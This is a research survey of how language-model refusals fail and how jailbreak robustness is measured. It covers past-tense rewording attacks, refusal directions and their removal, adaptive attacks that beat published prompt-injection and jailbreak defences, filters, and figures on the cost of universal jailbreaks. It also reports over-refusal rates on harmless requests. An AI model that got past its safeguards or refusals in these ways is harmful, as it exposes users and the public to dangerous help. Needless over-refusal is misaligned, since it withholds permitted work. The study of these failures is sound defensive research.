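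The past tense fits this account less well than encoded text does. It appears in every kind of writing, including the conversations used to train models to be helpful. It can be out-of-distribution only relative to the refusal examples, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published those for the models in the experiment.

Another explanation, which the paper raises when it discusses the future tense, is that models may treat historical questions as legitimate. People ask them for ordinary reasons, reference books answer them, and training for helpfulness rewards a good answer. The published summaries of the o1 models' reasoning provide some direct evidence for this. They often included a remark that the request might be harmful, followed by one that it was historical, and the model then answered. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the chain of thought has a causal influence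 on whether such models refuse, so these remarks may reflect reasoning that affected whether the models answered. Still, a summary is only a partial record of what a model computed, and the other models in the experiment produced no such reasoning.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard the fine-tuning test as confirmation of mismatched generalization, but both explanations predict its result. The 394 new examples could have supplied past-tense refusals that the original data lacked, or they could have corrected a learned tendency to treat historical questions as acceptable. Both explanations can also be true, since a model might learn to treat history as harmless because its refusal data included no historical questions.

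A better test would measure whether the fine-tuned model still answers harmless historical questions. If fine-tuning taught it to refuse questions about the past rather than to recognise harm in a new wording, it should start refusing these too. The over-refusal test doesn't settle this, because it used harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, not historical questions. It would also help to measure how much a request differs from the training data. Paul Wang's *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tunes three open models on 47 jailbreak prompts and tests them on 2,999 others at varying distances from the training prompts, computed from the models' internal representations. If unfamiliarity weakens refusal, the models should refuse less often as the distance grows.

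### Recognising harm and refusing it

Refusal rates alone cannot show whether a model failed to recognise a harmful request or recognised it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about encoded prompts and adds that the first failure calls for more or better safety data and the second for a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

Researchers can now partly separate how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared internal states at two points in a prompt. At the last word of the user's instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The team then altered these states while asking the model whether a harmless request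 could cause harm. Pushing the states in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them in the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no, although the same push made the model refuse ordinary requests.

Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact. *HARC* (2026) found that the effect varies by attack. One attack suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed the harmfulness signal while refusal stayed active, and a third suppressed both. No published study appears to have made these measurements for past-tense requests. A weak harmfulness signal on those requests would suggest that the model treats the historical question as harmless. A strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal would fit the out-of-distribution account better. It would also fit a model that detects the harm but treats the historical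 framing as making the request acceptable, as o1's summaries suggest.

Other experiments suggest that refusal training teaches a model more than a list of alarming words, contrary to the crudest version of the out-of-distribution account. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) removed such words from harmful requests and found that a Qwen model still refused all of them. SmolLM2, a weaker model, refused 66% of harmful requests with the words and 59% without them, but only 12% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that single words can shift refusals in small open models, though the effects on harmful requests were modest. Models evidently learn something about harm itself, but the past-tense result shows that this knowledge does not always lead them to refuse.

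### Why languages but not tenses?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the failure puzzling because earlier studies had shown that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They proposed that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need different representations for different tenses.

Research on languages suggests that refusal carries over from English to other languages, within limits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed a refusal direction, which is a model's average internal state on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, and removing the English one made models comply with harmful requests in other languages too. Even before the removal, refusal rates varied by language. Llama-3.1 8B complied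 with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to models separating harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English, which leaves the refusal signal weak.

For languages with little training data, even the shared direction is in doubt. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

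retained share = (*r*_English · *r*_other) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

where each *r* is the harmful-minus-harmless difference in one language. The share was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language they tabulated, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. These figures describe internal states, not how often the models refused.

So refusals carry over well only to some languages, and the contrast with tense is less sharp than it looked in 2024. Lack of exposure to Yoruba may explain why models fail to refuse requests in it, but it can't explain why they fail in the English past tense, which they understand well. A more likely difference is that changing the tense alters the request, while a good translation preserves it. Asking how people did something in the past is not quite the same as asking for help to do it now, even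 when one answer would serve both purposes. This favours the view that models treat historical questions as more legitimate, although nobody seems to have checked by comparing refusal directions across tenses.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the original experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest thing to a retest on text models is *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which put 60 harmful prompts into four tenses and two languages, for 480 test cases. Its design can separate the effect of tense from that of language, and its title indicates that the difference between past and future persisted. Mukhopadhyay (2026) found in *PAST2HARM* that past-tense wording also worked better than future-tense wording on image generators. That attack escalates over several turns, however, so the success rates are not comparable.

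OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it calls safe-completion instead of refusal-based training, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The 2024 results cannot show how well that method generalises.

A retest would also have to distinguish a model's own refusals from blocks by the filters around it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) made this distinction for harmless requests. On one difficult set, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter. As with robustness, models look much better on familiar tests of over-refusal. Current models consistently refused at most 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older test set, but between 15.2%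 and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one.

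## How do other researchers think jailbreak robustness should be measured and achieved?

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere extended the group's case against fixed attacks to defences built for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests of most of the twelve had found attack success rates near zero.

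Ten of the twelve tests concerned prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email, divert it from the user's task. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore such instructions, succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time in an adaptive one. The other two tests concerned jailbreaks, which succeeded on 98% of requests to a model with an optimised safety prompt and on 100% of requests to a model trained with circuit breakers, a method Andriushchenko had helped to develop.

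Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error probably explains little of this. But they assumed an attacker with ample computing power and, for attacks on filters, access to the filter's confidence score. Their results show that the defences can fail, though they deliberately did not address how much effort a real attacker would need.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, people found a successful attack every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Even so, the result is the reverse of what researchers found with images, where simple gradient algorithms easily beat human attackers. If the best attacks on text still depend on human ingenuity, nobody can yet build a fixed suite of attacks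 for language models that comes as close to the worst case as AutoAttack does for images.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that research on language models can repeat even the slow progress made on images. One reason is that language models have no equivalent of an image's correct label or of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change the image. For example, a prompt that supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it would count as a successful attack without revealing a weakness.

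The lack of a firm definition also affects tests of defences. If a developer filters a model's answers with the same judge that researchers use to score attacks, the system will get a perfect score, because the filter removes every answer the judge would mark as harmful. Any harmful answers that the judge misses still reach the user. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

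Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on smaller, exactly defined problems, as earlier work did by limiting perturbations to a size ε. One example is the test in which a model must never write "purple". For practical security, they think attacks on loosely defined targets are still worth demonstrating when the danger is clear.

They also report a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks may in one respect be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers. An image classifier must be able to give every label when it is correct, whereas a language model could always refuse to produce certain content. This is plausible for detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, but less so for the historical questions in the past-tense experiment, where a student and an attacker could use the same facts.

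### The case for a common test

MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard benchmarks for the AI industry, keeps its results comparable by using attacks that do not change in response to a model's answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The results cover eleven techniques, because the automated judge could not handle a twelfth.

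MLCommons tests every model with the same requests, techniques and judge, so a buyer can compare two models and a developer can compare two versions of one. With adaptive attacks, the result depends partly on the attackers' skill, so a model may look better only because a weaker team tested it. MLCommons also keeps its prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. It tests the unaltered requests too, which shows how much of the unsafe behaviour the attacks caused. For requests about violent crime, for example, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% without attacks to 16.67% with them.

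MLCommons's overall figure of 18.65% is compatible with the success rates near 100% that adaptive attackers report, because MLCommons averages over all its attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker uses whichever permitted attack works on each request. If one of eleven attacks worked on every request and the other ten never worked, the average would be 9% and the worst case 100%. The MLCommons average estimates how models respond to a typical borrowed attack, while the adaptive figure estimates whether a determined attacker can succeed. The evaluations also used different models, requests and judges.

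The average also hides large differences between models. The share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these three recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the reworked prompts, or gave answers that the judge failed to understand.

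Their judge also made mistakes on a set of answers that people had labelled, missing 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that much unsafe behaviour even from perfectly safe models, about twice the 18.65% that MLCommons measured under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the 18.65%, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating it as precise.

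Developers can test a model against both fixed prompts and adaptive attackers, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so a comparison with those models favours Astra. The adaptive attackers, which OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, respond to its answers over several turns. OpenAI reports how often Astra resists all *n* attempts, and larger values of *n* bring the measurement closer to the worst case. Both tests leave out the filters that protect the public product.

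A recent case suggests that fixed suites of attacks can still miss serious weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes tests in which the research organisation FAR.AI combined 67 known techniques in many ways but excluded attacks that adapt to their target. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in some field, and found none for GPT-5.5. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did find one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. The two teams may have tested different versions of OpenAI's safeguards, so the contrast is only suggestive.

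FAR.AI calls its fixed test a minimal standard, which a model can pass and still be insecure. But a model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use.

### Changing the model or filtering its answers

Circuit breakers are meant to stop a model from using what it knows to produce a harmful answer. When the model's internal states start to resemble those that produce such an answer, the training steers them towards nonsense. Many different prompts might lead to the same internal states, so developers would not have to anticipate each prompt. Attackers can still get around the method, as Nasr and colleagues showed with a 100% success rate.

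OpenAI's deliberative alignment instead teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them in its chain of thought before it answers. In principle, such a model should handle unfamiliar wording better than one that has only seen examples of refusals. But the o1 models, which OpenAI trained this way, answered most past-tense requests in the group's experiment.

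More recent training seems to have improved robustness. OpenAI reports that on its own set of hacking-related jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company attributes the gain to new training for robustness.

A proposal from Oregon State University would give a model several independent ways to refuse. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six different jailbreaks all weakened the same refusal direction in a model's internal states, and that removing this one direction was enough to disable refusal. Their training method finds the direction, removes it and teaches the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the new direction that the model has come to rely on and repeats the process. At each round it replaces every internal state *h* with

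*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the refusal directions found so far. The subtraction deletes whatever part of *h* lies along those directions, so the model has to learn to refuse by some other route. The finished model runs without the deletion and has all the routes available.

On average, the six attacks succeeded on 1.6% of requests to models trained this way, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests. Both results need a harder test. The attacks came from earlier work, and although some of them search for prompts that suit a particular model, none was designed to disable several refusal directions at once. The harmless requests came from two collections that had also supplied training examples, so the 88.5% figure may overstate how often the models answer unfamiliar harmless requests.

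Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested in their past-tense paper that rejecting harmful outputs seemed easier than patching every possible input. However a request is worded, a usable answer has to contain the harmful information. Anthropic built a system around this idea, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It uses two filters trained on artificial examples, which Anthropic generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it.

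Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. They also found that a filter that checked only the answer could miss harmful content whose meaning depended on the prompt. They replaced the separate filters with one that checks the answer together with the prompt, and paid people to attack both designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one.

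The new rate is about half the old one, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five.

The final version uses much less compute, because a simple check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive filter. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a method that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody in Anthropic's paid programme had found such a method for an intermediate version either, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether anyone finds a successful attack therefore depends on who is looking, as it did with the image defences.

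Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical of filters. Their attacks got past three of the four they tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Those filters were built to detect injected instructions, which can resemble ordinary office messages, and at least three of them were small models. Anthropic's system detects detailed weapons information, which is easier to recognise, and its designers could use much larger filters. Its refusal rate might not stay low if it were extended to subjects such as fraud or hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests are more alike.

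Filters also offer no protection once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave the filters out. The defence for an open model therefore has to be part of the model itself. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's attack team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Companies that control access to their models can use both approaches. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with filters and later detection of misuse. The boundary between the two approaches is also becoming less clear. The first check in Anthropic's latest system reads the internal states of the model it protects, much as researchers do when they look for a refusal direction.

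### How much robustness is enough?

Nasr and colleagues apply a strict standard from computer security, where a defence has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of resources. They accept a defence that would take an impossible amount of computation to break, as good encryption would, but not one that fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. The standard makes sense for universal jailbreaks, because once one skilled person finds one, many unskilled people can use it.

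No leading system appeared to meet that standard in December 2025, when Davies reported that AISI had broken every one it tested. If every system fails, a pass-or-fail standard cannot distinguish a model that takes minutes to break from one that takes days, so AISI also measures effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

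The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies with the subject. In the same talk, Davies said that one model took about 5 hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. He attributes the improvements to investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models, and found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

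Jailbreaking still took only modest effort in 2026. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the GPT-5.5 test. Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of the effort an attack requires, because AISI introduced an automated attack in February that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

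FAR.AI measures robustness by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 it tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking either model at $14,000 or more.

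That last figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of random search with FAR.AI's techniques. An attacker who adapts to the model might pay less. Even without adapting, experts did much better than random search on Grok 4.5. Of the 500 combinations they chose, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The experts found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

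The price of finding a jailbreak is also not the price of each harmful answer. Leaving aside the cost of running the model,

cost per harmful answer = cost of finding the jailbreak ÷ number of harmful answers obtained before repair

If a jailbreak method costs $14,000 to find and yields 1,000 answers, each answer costs $14. If the developer blocks it after ten answers, each costs $1,400. Fast repair therefore adds to security even when it can't prevent the first success, provided that attackers can't restore the method with a small change. The quality of the answers also matters. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of the kind that had beaten their older filters, its accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

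Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in one internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra would resist 100 attempts in a row about 81% of the time, but 1,000 only about 12% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but the effect of repetition explains why developers also limit attempts by watching for suspicious accounts.

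Rando and colleagues report the view that such layered, probabilistic protection may be good enough. That depends on how much harm a single successful jailbreak can do. A few leaked answers about minor fraud may be tolerable, but one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon is not.

The US government and Anthropic have already disagreed about this in practice. On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that officials acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the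 administration stressed that the report of it came from a trusted partner.

The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July. Anthropic then proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and invited outside researchers to report new ones. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely that gain applies, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover the method.
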